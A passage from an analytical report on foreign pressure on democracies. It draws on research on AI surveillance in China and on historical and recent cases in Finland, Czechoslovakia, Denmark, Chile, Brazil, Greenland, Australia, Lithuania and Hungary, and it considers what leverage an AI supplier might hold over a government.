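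The evidence that mass armies led to redistribution is stronger. Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected inheritance tax rates for nineteen countries from 1816 to 2000. Governments taxed large inheritances much more heavily when they mobilised millions of men for war, while the spread of voting rights seems to have made little difference. Scheve and Stasavage argue that people thought it fair for the rich to pay more if the poor risked their lives. The high cost of the two world wars may also explain part of the increase.

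Most rich democracies have given up mass armies. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and France, Italy and Germany ended or suspended it between the late 1990s and 2011. None of these countries took the vote away from the people they no longer needed as soldiers. But taxes on the rich fell. In the United States, the top income tax rate went from 94 percent at the end of the Second World War to 37 percent now, partly for reasons unrelated to the army.

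This suggests that citizens who become less useful to a government may lose generous policies long before they lose the vote. It is only a partial test of fears about AI, because these governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

### Surveillance and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence that AI helps governments control their citizens comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area.

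Officials buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what officials have already bought. Weather that usually favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

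The contracts also helped the industry. Companies produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning their first government contract than before it, including products for commercial customers. They became more likely to export. Political control and technical progress can therefore support each other, at least in an industry where the government is a large customer with a lot of data to share.

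The weather evidence makes the result more convincing but leaves some doubt. A local government that buys facial recognition may also recruit informers or censor more, and either could discourage protest. The unrest data come from news reports, so tighter censorship could make a place look calmer than it was. In November 2022, after the period studied, people in many heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within weeks.

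Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) comes closer to testing whether rulers provide less for people they can watch more closely. Chinese counties installed digital surveillance systems at different times, so he compared how their policies changed after installation. Counties with the systems spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. He argues that surveillance lets officials identify and arrest a few opponents instead of having to keep everyone fairly content.

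If that is right, a government could start to neglect people before AI can replace its soldiers. But Chinese county officials don't face competitive elections. A mayor in a democracy who cut public services would still have to win votes, even with very good surveillance.

### Surveillance exports and importing countries

Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman also studied who buys this technology abroad, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). They compiled data on 1,636 AI export deals to 136 countries. China led in facial recognition, with 201 export deals compared with 128 for the United States.

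Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. Purchases of American AI and of other advanced Chinese technology did not show the same pattern. Political institutions in the importing countries tended to get worse around the time they bought the Chinese surveillance AI.

The timing does not show that the imports caused the decline. A president planning a crackdown may buy cameras first, and would probably have weakened the courts without them. The data also record deals rather than how police used the equipment, so a system for monitoring airport queues could count as much as one for tracking protesters. They leave out other tools of control, such as spyware.

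*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, examines what happens after countries import technology from the Chinese company Huawei. They found that it increased digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies. They attribute the difference to democracies' privacy laws, institutions that punish government abuses, and active civic groups. Much of the equipment was ordinary telecommunications technology from before the current generation of AI, so newer systems could have larger effects.

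Their result fits the research on oil, which suggests that oil also strengthens dictators more than it endangers established democracies. The result is less reassuring for a country already backsliding, because a leader who weakens the courts first removes one of the protections that Carter and Carter describe and still has the surveillance equipment that the country bought as a democracy.

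## Historical cases of democracies under foreign pressure, 1938 to 1991

This section covers Finland, Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Chile, which all had elected parliaments when a much stronger state put pressure on them. Their histories are detailed enough to follow individual decisions, whereas averages over many countries don't show who gave way or whether anyone could have refused. For each country, the section describes what the stronger state wanted, how it could apply pressure, who at home cooperated and why, which institutions survived, and what explains the result.

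### Finland, 1944 to 1991

*Finlandization* usually means that a small country adapts its policies to suit a powerful neighbour while remaining formally independent. West German conservatives popularised the word in the late 1960s to attack Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of improving relations with the Eastern bloc. *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* (Arter, 2022) uses it for both Soviet efforts to influence Finland and the Finnish habit of guessing what Soviet leaders would dislike and avoiding it.

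The Soviet Union fought Finland twice between 1939 and 1944 and took about a tenth of its territory, but never occupied the rest. After the armistice of September 1944, Soviet leaders wanted to be sure that no Western army could attack through Finland. Later they also wanted a say in who governed it. At first they could press Finland hard through war reparations, a naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki, and a Soviet-led Control Commission that supervised the armistice. After those ended, they could still use trade, a treaty that let them ask for military talks, and Finnish memories of the war.

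#### The trials and the danger of a coup

The Control Commission wanted Finland to punish the politicians who had led it into war in 1941. Parliament passed a retroactive law, and between November 1945 and February 1946 a special court tried eight wartime leaders. Twelve of the court's fifteen members sat in parliament, and the others were the presidents of the two highest courts and a law professor. The commission objected when the court seemed likely to be lenient, and the court then convicted all eight. Former president Risto Ryti received ten years of hard labour, but by 1949 he and the others were free. The trials violated judicial independence, although the ordinary courts carried on as before.

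In early 1948 a Communist ran Finland's interior ministry and Communists dominated the State Police, so many Finns feared a coup like the one in Prague that February. No coup took place. In May parliament voted no confidence in the interior minister, and President Juho Kusti Paasikivi dismissed him. The Communists' electoral alliance, the Finnish People's Democratic League, lost seats in the July election. The Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm then formed a minority government without the League, and a new security service replaced the State Police.

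Finland signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in April 1948. It promised to resist any attack through its territory by Germany or Germany's allies, with Soviet help if necessary, and the two countries agreed to confer if such an attack threatened. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, by the historians Holmila and Ahonen, points out that Finland negotiated its treaty, whereas Stalin forced similar ones on Eastern Europe. Finnish negotiators obtained a clause recognising Finland's wish to stay out of conflicts between the great powers.

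#### The Night Frost of 1958

After the 1958 election, Fagerholm formed a coalition with 137 of the 200 seats in parliament. It left out the People's Democratic League, which had just become the largest group, and included Social Democrats whom Soviet leaders regarded as enemies. When a worried colleague asked the Social Democratic leader, Väinö Tanner, to keep one of them out, Tanner replied that they were forming the Finnish government, not the Soviet one.

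The Soviet Union held up talks with Finland on trade, fishing rights and a canal, and withdrew its ambassador without naming a successor. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that a "night frost" had settled on relations. In November the Agrarian League, the party of Finland's new president, Urho Kekkonen, made its ministers resign, and the whole government resigned in December. US senator Hubert Humphrey had offered economic support, but Finnish officials declined because they thought it would do more harm than good.

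This case comes close to showing that a foreign state can overrule voters. A government backed by more than two-thirds of parliament fell after the Soviet Union withheld things Finland wanted. But Kekkonen disliked the coalition too, and historians still argue about his motives. Holmila and Ahonen contrast him with Paasikivi, who had defended a Social Democratic minority government against constant Soviet criticism. The Soviet Union was in a stronger position then, since it still had the base at Porkkala and was collecting reparations. The outcomes therefore probably differed more because of the two presidents than because of the amount of pressure, although the 1958 coalition was also easier to bring down because it needed Kekkonen's party for its majority.

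#### The Note Crisis of 1961

Kekkonen faced a difficult re-election in early 1962. Six parties, including the Social Democrats and the conservative National Coalition, had united behind Olavi Honka, a former chancellor of justice. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet government sent Finland a note asking for military consultations under the 1948 treaty and citing the danger from West Germany.

Kekkonen dissolved parliament two weeks later. This meant Honka's supporters would have to campaign against each other for parliament while campaigning together for the presidency. Kekkonen then travelled to Novosibirsk to meet Khrushchev, who expressed confidence in him personally and agreed to postpone the consultations. Honka withdrew, and Kekkonen won 199 of the 300 electoral votes.

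Holmila and Ahonen describe a continuing dispute about the note. The historian Hannu Rautkallio argues that Kekkonen had Soviet leaders stage the crisis so that he would look indispensable, which would mean that an elected leader used a foreign power against his domestic opponents. Kekkonen's biographer, Juhani Suomi, defends him. In Suomi's account, the Soviet Union interfered for its own reasons and Kekkonen benefited. Singleton's *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'* attributes the strained relations of those years more to the conflict between East and West than to Finnish politics. Whether Rautkallio or Suomi is right, voters lost the main opposition candidate even though no one tampered with the ballots.

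#### The presidential election that did not happen

In January 1973 parliament extended Kekkonen's term by four years, which cancelled the presidential election due in 1974. Kekkonen had said he would not stand in an ordinary election. Such a law needed five-sixths of the votes to pass without waiting for a new parliament. The minutes of the Parliament of Finland (1973) record 170 votes in favour, 28 against and one blank. If about six supporters had voted no, the bill would have had to wait until after the next parliamentary election.

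The same rule had protected voters before. In October 1949, 38 Communist members blocked a two-year extension of Paasikivi's term that all the other parties supported, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1949).

In 1973 the parties had different reasons for agreeing. Speakers for the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the People's Democratic League all praised Kekkonen's handling of foreign policy. But the League's speaker complained that some on the right backed Kekkonen in order to secure a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community, which the League opposed. Arter writes that Soviet leaders would accept that agreement only if Kekkonen stayed in office. Parliament approved the trade agreement in November by 141 votes to 36, according to Finland 100's *Important dates*, six months after Finland had signed a cooperation agreement with the Soviet bloc's economic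 organisation. Holmila and Ahonen think Finland could probably have refused to sign with the Soviet bloc without much harm to itself, but nobody tried to refuse.

Veikko Vennamo, who led the small Rural Party, told parliament that every legal expert consulted by its constitutional committee considered the bill unlawful. Another member shouted that this was false. Vennamo also claimed that the deciding votes would come from twelve deputies who had left his party after being offered public money. The bribery is his allegation, but the bill would indeed have failed if those twelve had opposed it.

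Kekkonen would probably have won a normal election, since he won easily in 1978 with nearly all the large parties behind him. The law may therefore have made little difference to who governed, but it took away the public's chance to decide, and it did so through a procedure the constitution allowed.

#### Self-censorship and excluded parties

Finnish law restricted criticism of the Soviet Union. The 1947 peace treaty banned anti-Soviet propaganda, and from 1948 journalists risked two years in prison for slandering a foreign state if the president chose to press charges. Arter also describes a great deal of self-censorship. Some people kept quiet because they feared Soviet reprisals, and others because it helped their careers.

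In 1963, a leading Helsinki publisher released Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novel about a Soviet labour camp, but it rejected his *Gulag Archipelago* in the 1970s. During that decade, it became taboo to say in public that the Soviet Union had invaded Finland in 1939. Self-censorship increased as the war became more distant, but it should have decreased if fear of invasion were the only cause.

Three non-socialist Finnish parties stayed out of government in the 1970s for what politicians called "general reasons", meaning that someone powerful objected to them. One was the National Coalition, which remained in opposition even after its best result to that date, in 1979. Arter reports that the two leading figures at the Soviet embassy seem to have disagreed about whether to allow it into government. He thinks a party needed the approval of Soviet leaders, Kekkonen or both. Holmila and Ahonen say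 that Kekkonen's opinion was decisive. On either account, a party could win votes for years with no realistic chance of governing.

#### What survived, and why

Finland kept competitive parliamentary elections throughout. Parliament ended its term early in 1972 and 1975, but *The Finnish Recession Elections of 1975* (1976) attributes this to conflicts over economic policy. The press remained free on most subjects. The army repeatedly turned down Soviet proposals for joint exercises, and its commander in the late 1970s, Lauri Sutela, sometimes didn't tell President Kekkonen about Soviet approaches because he feared Kekkonen might give way. This protected Finnish independence but weakened civilian control of the army.

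Finland's democracy began to recover before the Soviet Union collapsed. The Social Democrat Mauno Koivisto won the presidency in 1982, although the Centre Party's chairman had talked with Soviet officials about trade deals that would help his party's candidate. In 1987 the National Coalition returned to government and supplied the prime minister. Finland later limited presidents to two consecutive terms.

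Soviet leaders left most Finnish institutions alone because they benefited from a quiet border and knew from the war that conquering Finland would mean heavy losses. Finnish democracy suffered most in the presidency. As Arter explains, the constitution let the president direct foreign policy, appoint governments and stand for re-election without limit. Once politicians believed that only President Kekkonen could manage relations with the Soviet Union, opposing him seemed irresponsible.

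### Czechoslovakia, 1938 and 1948

In 1938 Adolf Hitler wanted to destroy Czechoslovakia, though in public he spoke only of the rights of its three million German speakers. He threatened war and worked through the Sudeten German Party, which had won most German speakers' votes in 1935. Its leader, Konrad Henlein, kept making demands the government could not accept. Czechoslovakia had strong border defences, an army of more than a million men after mobilisation, and an alliance with France.

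But France would not fight. At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany should have Czechoslovakia's border regions, where the defences were. The Czechoslovak government, which had no seat at the conference, accepted the same day and never asked parliament to approve the loss of territory.

Czechoslovakia's democracy broke down after Germany took the Sudetenland in 1938 but before German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands, including Prague, in March 1939. The foreign threat caused the crisis, but Czech politicians weakened their own institutions in response. President Edvard Beneš resigned in October 1938. Czech politicians banned the Communist Party and merged most of the other Czech parties into two, and in December parliament gave the government power to rule by decree. Some politicians hoped to avoid provoking Germany, while others blamed party politics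 for the loss of the Sudetenland.

In February 1948 the Soviet Union wanted Czechoslovakia firmly in its bloc but had no troops there. It exerted influence mainly through the Czechoslovak Communist Party, which had won 38 percent of the vote in 1946 and held both the premiership and the interior ministry. In 1947 Stalin had also made the government withdraw from talks on U.S. Marshall Plan aid.

The crisis began when the interior minister ignored a cabinet order to stop replacing senior police officers with Communists. Twelve ministers from three other parties resigned, expecting Beneš, who was president again, to reject their resignations or call an election. The Social Democrats stayed, so the Communist prime minister, Klement Gottwald, still had a majority of the cabinet. Communists armed a workers' militia and took over ministries and newspapers, while the army stayed in its barracks.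 Beneš accepted the resignations on 25 February. The election in May offered voters a single list of candidates.

Finland was in a similar position that month. It too had stayed out of the Marshall Plan and had a Communist interior minister. But Finland's Social Democrats opposed the Communists, its army was loyal to Paasikivi, and its Communists had much less support. Soviet leaders may also have wanted Finland less.

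### Denmark under occupation, 1940 to 1943

German troops invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, mainly to reach Norway. The government surrendered within hours. Germany wanted calm, food and transport routes. It could have imposed direct rule by force, but it left the king, parliament, courts and police in place because that required fewer German soldiers and officials.

Denmark's main parties formed a coalition and cooperated with the German occupiers. According to the National Museum of Denmark, they wanted to preserve as much self-government as possible and protect the country from harsh German measures and from the Danish Nazis. The government refused to introduce anti-Jewish laws. But after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Danish police arrested hundreds of Communists, including members of parliament. Parliament then unanimously banned the Communist Party, although the constitution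 protected freedom of association.

Denmark held a parliamentary election in March 1943. Turnout was 89.5 percent and the Social Democrats came first with 44.5 percent, according to *Elections to the XI. Folketing of the Danish Rigsdag*. The four main coalition parties won about 93 percent between them. The Danish Nazis won about 2 percent, as did Danish Unity, which opposed cooperation with Germany. Many people may have voted mainly to show that they still wanted a parliament, and they could not vote for the Communists, so the result may overstate support for the government's policy.

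That summer, strikes and sabotage spread across the country. The Royal Danish Library's *The August Uprising 1943* recounts how German authorities issued an ultimatum demanding a severe crackdown, including martial law and a ban on strikes. The government refused on 28 August and stopped functioning. German forces disarmed the Danish army, and Danish sailors sank much of the navy. Senior civil servants ran the ministries without elected ministers until 1945.

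In October 1943 German police tried to deport Denmark's Jews. More than 7,000 escaped to Sweden, and about 95 percent of Danish Jews survived the war, according to the Canadian Museum of History's *The Second World War and the German Occupation*.

Danish institutions survived three years of German occupation because they were useful to both Germany and the Danes. The government stopped cooperating when keeping order meant using those institutions against strikers and saboteurs. Denmark held a free election soon after the liberation, so ending cooperation did not permanently end its democracy.

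### Chile, 1970 to 1973

The socialist Salvador Allende won Chile's presidential election in September 1970 with 36 percent of the vote. Since he had no majority, Congress had to choose between the top two candidates. The US government wanted Congress to reject him and, after Congress confirmed him, wanted his government to fail. The main account of what it did is *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report for the Senate committee chaired by Frank Church.

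#### American pressure

The CIA encouraged Chilean officers to stage a coup before Congress voted in October 1970 on whether to confirm Salvador Allende as president. The army's commander, René Schneider, opposed any coup, and plotters fatally shot him while trying to kidnap him. The murder rallied Chileans behind the constitution, and Congress confirmed Allende by a large majority. Between his election and the coup of September 1973, the CIA spent about $8 million against him. Much of it went to opposition parties and to *El Mercurio*, the largest opposition newspaper.

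Economic pressure involved much larger sums. American bilateral aid to Chile fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971. The US Export-Import Bank stopped issuing new credits, and the World Bank made no new loans to Chile under Allende. Allende's government found some other lenders, including the International Monetary Fund and communist countries. The United States continued its aid to the Chilean armed forces, which kept American officials in touch with the officers who could remove Allende.

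#### Chilean causes

Allende's government raised wages, froze prices and took over large parts of industry. Output grew at first, but by the time of the coup, prices were rising by several hundred percent a year and many goods were scarce. Lorry owners and shopkeepers went on strike. The Christian Democrats, who had helped confirm Allende in 1970, allied with the right. Their alliance won about 55 percent of the vote in the March 1973 congressional election, which was not enough to remove him.

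In August the lower house of Congress accused the government of breaking the constitution and called on the military to help end the violations. The army's commander, Carlos Prats, who had defended the elected government, lost the support of his generals and resigned. Augusto Pinochet replaced him and joined the coup less than three weeks later. The new rulers closed Congress and banned or suspended political parties. The courts stayed open but rarely challenged them.

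#### How much the foreign pressure mattered

The Senate staff found no evidence that the United States took a direct part in the 1973 coup in Chile, although the CIA had kept in contact with plotters. *Coverup in The Senate* (1975), an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, objected that the committee's conclusions rested on half-truths and omissions, since American presidents and companies had supported Allende's opponents for years.

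The dispute is partly about what counts as responsibility for the coup. American money helped the opposition keep going, and the loss of credit made shortages worse, but nobody can say by how much. Falling copper prices and Allende's own policies also damaged the economy. The generals presumably knew that the United States would welcome a coup. But they commanded the troops, and much of Chile's political class wanted them to act. American pressure probably made the coup more likely without being enough to cause it.

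### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the stronger state wanted | Democratic parties | Police and army | National elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1944–1991 | A secure border and a friendly president | Often competed for Soviet favour | Under non-Communist control from 1948 | Continued, except for president in 1974 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938–1939 | Destruction of the state | Mostly united until Munich | Ready to fight | None before the occupation |
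| Czechoslovakia, 1948 | Communist rule | Split | Communists ran the police, army stood aside | Single list from May 1948 |
| Denmark, 1940–1943 | Calm, food and transport | United | Police loyal, but German troops dominant | Held in 1943, without the Communists |
| Chile, 1970–1973 | Allende's removal | Split | Army turned on the government | Free in March 1973, then none until 1989 |

**The stronger state's aims** fit the outcomes best. Democracy lasted longest where that state could get what it wanted without replacing the government, as in Finland and, for three years, Denmark. No concession would have satisfied Hitler in 1938. But historians often infer a government's aims from what it later did, which makes this explanation easy to fit to any result. In 1947 Finns could not know whether Stalin wanted a buffer or another satellite.

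**Unity among democratic parties** has a more mixed record. Splits between these parties helped the Communists take power in Prague in 1948 and the generals in Chile, while unity kept the Danish Nazis out of government. But the Danish parliament was also united when it banned the Communists, and the Finnish parliament was nearly united when it cancelled an election. Democracy needs parties that compete for office but agree not to seek foreign help against each other, and in the 1970s Finland's parties often did neither.

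**Control of the police and army** distinguished Finland from Czechoslovakia in 1948, and it decided the outcome in Chile. It matters most when the stronger state relies on people inside the country. In 1938, Czechoslovakia's army was loyal, but the government judged that the country could not beat Germany alone.

Alternative partners helped only if they were willing to share the burden. France abandoned a formal alliance in 1938, and the loans Chile found elsewhere did not end its shortages. Finland gained more from decades of ordinary trade with Western Europe than it would have from Humphrey's offer of emergency help, because trade made it less dependent without forcing it to choose a side.

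Willingness to make coercion difficult also mattered. Soviet leaders had learned that invading Finland meant heavy losses, and Danish cooperation let Germany use fewer troops, so both countries could refuse some demands. In 1958, however, the Soviet Union could put pressure on Finland simply by delaying talks. Measures like that are harder to deter because the stronger state loses so little by trying them.

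Five cases are too few to separate five explanations that overlap this much. The comparison between Finland and Czechoslovakia in 1948 is the most useful because they faced the same foreign power at the same time, but even they differed in the strength of their Communists and in their importance to Stalin.

### What the choice of cases hides

These cases are famous because the pressure was intense and the consequences dramatic, but many attempts at pressure fail or leave little trace. Levin's count of election interventions and Berger and colleagues' estimates of how democracy fared under foreign-backed leaders are better guides to how often foreign interference does harm.

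Historians also lack access to some of the records. The National Security Archive (2025) notes that the Church Committee published its case history of Chile while four others, including those on Congo, Indonesia and Laos, stayed secret. For Finland, Arter warns that historians still cannot consult Soviet sources from the Brezhnev era. They therefore know much more about what Finnish politicians did than about what Soviet leaders asked them to do, which may make Finland's compliance look more voluntary than it was.

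An AI supplier would lack most of the means of pressure used in these cases. It could cut off a service but not occupy a capital, so a government that defied its threats would risk economic damage rather than invasion. Finland's caution was easier to justify than similar caution toward an AI supplier would be, because Soviet troops had attacked Finland within living memory. A contract for computing services also gives the supplier no close equivalent to a local Communist party with its own militia or a general ready to close parliament.

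Self-censorship can happen without a military threat, though. A minister could drop a policy because a supplier might dislike it, even if the supplier never threatened anything. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. Even in Finland, where historians have had decades to study the archives, they still disagree about how much Soviet leaders demanded.

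## Recent cases of economic and political coercion of democracies

Since 2020 the United States and China have used tariffs, sanctions and customs barriers to try to change decisions in smaller democracies. Neither threatened to cut off AI in the cases below, but each case shows how courts, parliaments and voters behaved when a country with a much larger economy made demands of them.

A government may give up a policy, voters may replace the government, or the country's institutions may weaken. These outcomes should be distinguished because any of them can happen without the others. Foreign pressure may also have had little to do with whichever one occurred.

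### Brazil, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the United States tried to stop the trial of former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro, whom prosecutors had charged with plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In a letter to Lula on 9 July, Donald Trump called the trial a witch hunt, said it should end immediately, and announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods.

The tariff took effect on 6 August, adding a 40 percent duty to an existing 10 percent. Nearly 700 types of product, which made up more than 40 percent of Brazil's exports to the United States, were exempt from the extra duty. These included aircraft, orange juice and oil, but not coffee or beef. On 30 July the US Treasury had also imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice in charge of the case.

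The court continued the trial, and on 11 September a panel of justices convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. The Treasury then sanctioned Moraes's wife as well, but within months the United States began withdrawing its measures. In November, when coffee cost Americans nearly a fifth more than a year before, Trump removed the extra duty from coffee, beef and other foods. In December the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes and his wife. The rest of the extra duty ended after the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind it did not authorise tariffs.

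Brazil may have conceded a little. Two days before the Treasury lifted the sanctions, Brazil's lower house passed a bill to shorten sentences for the coup plot, and American officials welcomed it. But Bolsonaro's allies had been campaigning for an amnesty since before the tariffs, so they hardly needed American pressure to vote for it. Lula vetoed the bill in January, and Bolsonaro was still serving a 27-year sentence in October 2026, under house arrest, according to KJZZ's *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026).

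#### Opinion and the election

Lula's approval rating in polls by the Brazilian company Quaest rose from 40 percent in May 2025 to 46 percent in August and 48 percent in October. In July about seven in ten Brazilians told Quaest that Trump was wrong to impose the tariff over Bolsonaro's trial. Food prices were also easing, so the tariff probably explains only some of the rise.

Whatever Lula gained, he trailed a year later in the first round of the presidential election. On 4 October 2026, Bolsonaro's son Flávio won 47.03 percent and Lula 45.16 percent, according to El Comercio's *¿Quién ganó las elecciones en Brasil 2026?* (2026). Flávio had promised closer ties with Trump and a pardon for his father. The last polls before the run-off put Flávio at 51 percent, within the margin of error. Lula won the run-off on 25 October with 51.79 percent, a lead of 4.4 million votes.

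It is unclear whether American trade and diplomatic pressure decided Lula's run-off victory over Flávio Bolsonaro, because Lula had trailed by two points under the same pressure three weeks earlier. He presented himself as the defender of Brazilian sovereignty against that pressure, as Búsqueda's *Lula derrota a Flávio Bolsonaro y es reelegido presidente de Brasil* (2026) reports, and he accused his opponent of wanting to govern with the American flag. But Big Bang News' *Lula da Silva ganó un histórico balotaje a Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) lists other developments between the rounds. Ten days before the vote, Congress cut the working week from 44 hours to 40 without a cut in pay. The government also raised Bolsa Família, a benefit that reaches almost 50 million people, by 15 percent. Abstention fell from 21 to 19 percent.

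#### A disputed result

Flávio Bolsonaro refused to accept the result and said he would ask the courts to annul it. He mainly objected to Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin's decision to extend voting by two hours after Lula's campaign reported that some cities had withdrawn buses. Some polling stations had already closed, so Bolsonaro argued that the extension treated voters unequally (Senado Notícias, *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação*, 2026). His own campaign had asked for extensions in several states because of heavy rain.

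The extra hours can't have changed the winner. Jovem Pan's *TSE considera eleição ‘decidida’* (2026) reports that 34,319 votes were cast in them, less than 1 percent of Lula's lead. Bolsonaro also claimed that officials had removed his party's monitors from the electoral court's secure computer room. The court replied that the room is never open to visitors and that it had images of the party's monitors watching the count elsewhere, according to Jornal do Commercio's *TSE desmente Flávio Bolsonaro sobre retirada de fiscais de sala-cofre* (2026).

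Still, the objection to the extended hours had some basis. Jovem Pan reports that some members of the electoral court privately thought annulment would have been the best response to the confusion, if anyone had ordered it before the results came out. The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, publicly defended the count. MS Notícias' *TSE desmente Flávio derrotado sobre fiscais da sala-cofre* (2026) reports that the president of the Senate did too.

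Brazil's courts stood by their decisions under foreign pressure, but they now face a defeated candidate with almost 60 million votes who rejects the result. His father had attacked the voting system long before the tariffs, so the distrust is mainly domestic in origin. Lula's campaign also accused Meta, an American company, of using its algorithms against him. Meta denied this but admitted that technical errors had switched off some of his advertisements, according to The Standard's *Brazil's Lula clinches poll victory, Bolsonaro seeks to annul election* (2026). The article contains no evidence that Meta did this deliberately or that it affected the vote.

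### Denmark and Greenland, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using military or economic force to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of about 57,000 people within the Kingdom of Denmark. A year later he threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs of 10 percent, rising to 25 percent, that would last until they agreed to a sale. He dropped the threat four days later, after talks with NATO's secretary general about a wider agreement on the Arctic.

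Trump, the Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen and the Greenlandic prime minister Jens-Frederik Nielsen signed an agreement on Greenland in New York on 22 September 2026. It lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik, set up "defence areas" at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and add others later. Fakti.bg's *Denmark ratifies agreement with the US on Greenland* (2026) says that the parties must coordinate decisions on new areas and that the agreement also allows for parts of Trump's planned missile defence system. Greenland stays under Danish sovereignty, and its people keep the right to decide their own future.

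The United States thus got much less than it had demanded. How much Denmark gave up is harder to judge, because a 1951 treaty already let American forces operate widely in Greenland, and Danish ministers had said for months that they would welcome more of them. In June 2025, while Trump was demanding Greenland, the Danish parliament also voted 94 to 11 for an agreement allowing American bases in Denmark proper, according to The Irish Times' *Denmark greenlights US military bases on Danish soil* (2025). That agreement extended one made with the Biden administration in 2023, so it was not a response to Trump's demand. The foreign minister said Denmark could end it if the United States tried to annex any part of Greenland.

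In November 2026, Greenland's parliament approved the Greenland agreement without opposition, and Denmark's then approved it by 109 votes to none, CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers* reports. But the governments had negotiated in private for months, and members could only accept or reject the finished text. Rejecting it might have revived the crisis, so a unanimous vote could mean that members supported the terms or that they feared the consequences of rejecting them.

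Voters had a less direct say, since neither country held a referendum on the agreement. Greenlanders elected a new parliament in March 2025, and four of its five parties formed a coalition partly in response to Trump. In Denmark's March 2026 election, Frederiksen's Social Democrats lost seats but remained the largest party, and she was still prime minister when the agreement was signed.

The agreement would continue to apply if Greenland became independent, and this term may matter more in the long run than the number of bases. Greenlandic voters could choose to leave Denmark, but they would inherit the American defence areas. This would limit what they could decide, although any small Arctic state would probably have had to negotiate something similar with the United States.

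### Australia and Lithuania under Chinese pressure

In April 2020 Australia's government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the following months China imposed duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley and up to 218 percent on wine, and stopped or obstructed imports of coal, timber, lobster, cotton and some beef. In November the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances, including Australia's ban on Huawei in its 5G network, its laws against foreign interference, and hostile reporting in its media. Some of these were ordinary policy disputes, but a democratic government should not be able to stop hostile reporting.

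China did not restrict Australian iron ore because it could not easily replace it. Most producers of the targeted goods found other customers. Coal went to India, Japan and South Korea, and barley to Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. In September 2021 Australia's treasurer estimated that annual exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by about A$5.4 billion, while exports of the same goods to the rest of the world had grown by A$4.4 billion, a figure inflated by high coal prices. Winemakers did far worse because they lost a market worth more than A$1 billion a year, and few drinkers elsewhere wanted the expensive reds they had made for it.

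Australia kept the Huawei ban and the interference laws, and in 2021 it agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. The government that had resisted China lost the 2022 election, mostly over domestic issues. Its Labor successor took a softer tone with China and suspended Australia's complaints at the World Trade Organization, but didn't reverse the main policies. China removed the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024, and had lifted its last restrictions on beef and lobster by early 2025.

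In 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". China responded by downgrading diplomatic relations, and in December Lithuanian goods disappeared from its customs system. Lithuanian exports to China then fell by about 80 percent, but China had been buying only about 1 percent of Lithuania's total exports. China put more effective pressure on Lithuania by telling multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts in goods they sold to China. German companies with factories in Lithuania warned the Lithuanian government that they might have to leave.

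To help Lithuania, Taiwan promised a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, and the European Union brought a case against China at the World Trade Organization, which it later let lapse. In 2023 the EU also adopted a law that allows it to retaliate as a bloc when another state coerces a member. The Lithuanian government did not rename the office, but the country's president called the name a mistake in January 2022. After the opposition won the 2024 election, largely on other issues, the new government said it wanted normal relations with China. In early 2026 the prime minister, Inga Ruginienė, said that Lithuania had jumped in front of a train and lost. The feeling that the policy had achieved nothing did more to undermine it than the trade losses did.

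Chinese pressure did not visibly damage elections or courts in either country. Any effects it had were on foreign policy and on what politicians thought worth saying.

### Hungary's election of April 2026

Hungary differs from the other cases because the leader with powerful foreign allies was already in office. Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010, and V-Dem had classed the country as an electoral autocracy for several years. If such a government could lose an election, foreign support and control of the state would not be enough to end electoral competition.

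#### The institutions before the vote

Fidesz had used its two-thirds majorities to rewrite the constitution and fill the constitutional court, the prosecution service, the audit office and the media regulator. Hungary's parliament also redrew many constituencies in 2024 and abolished limits on campaign spending in 2025, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The election commission's permanent members had terms until 2031. The main public television channel gave the government and Fidesz about 65 percent of its news airtime. It gave the main opposition party, TISZA, 29 percent, and that coverage was mostly negative.

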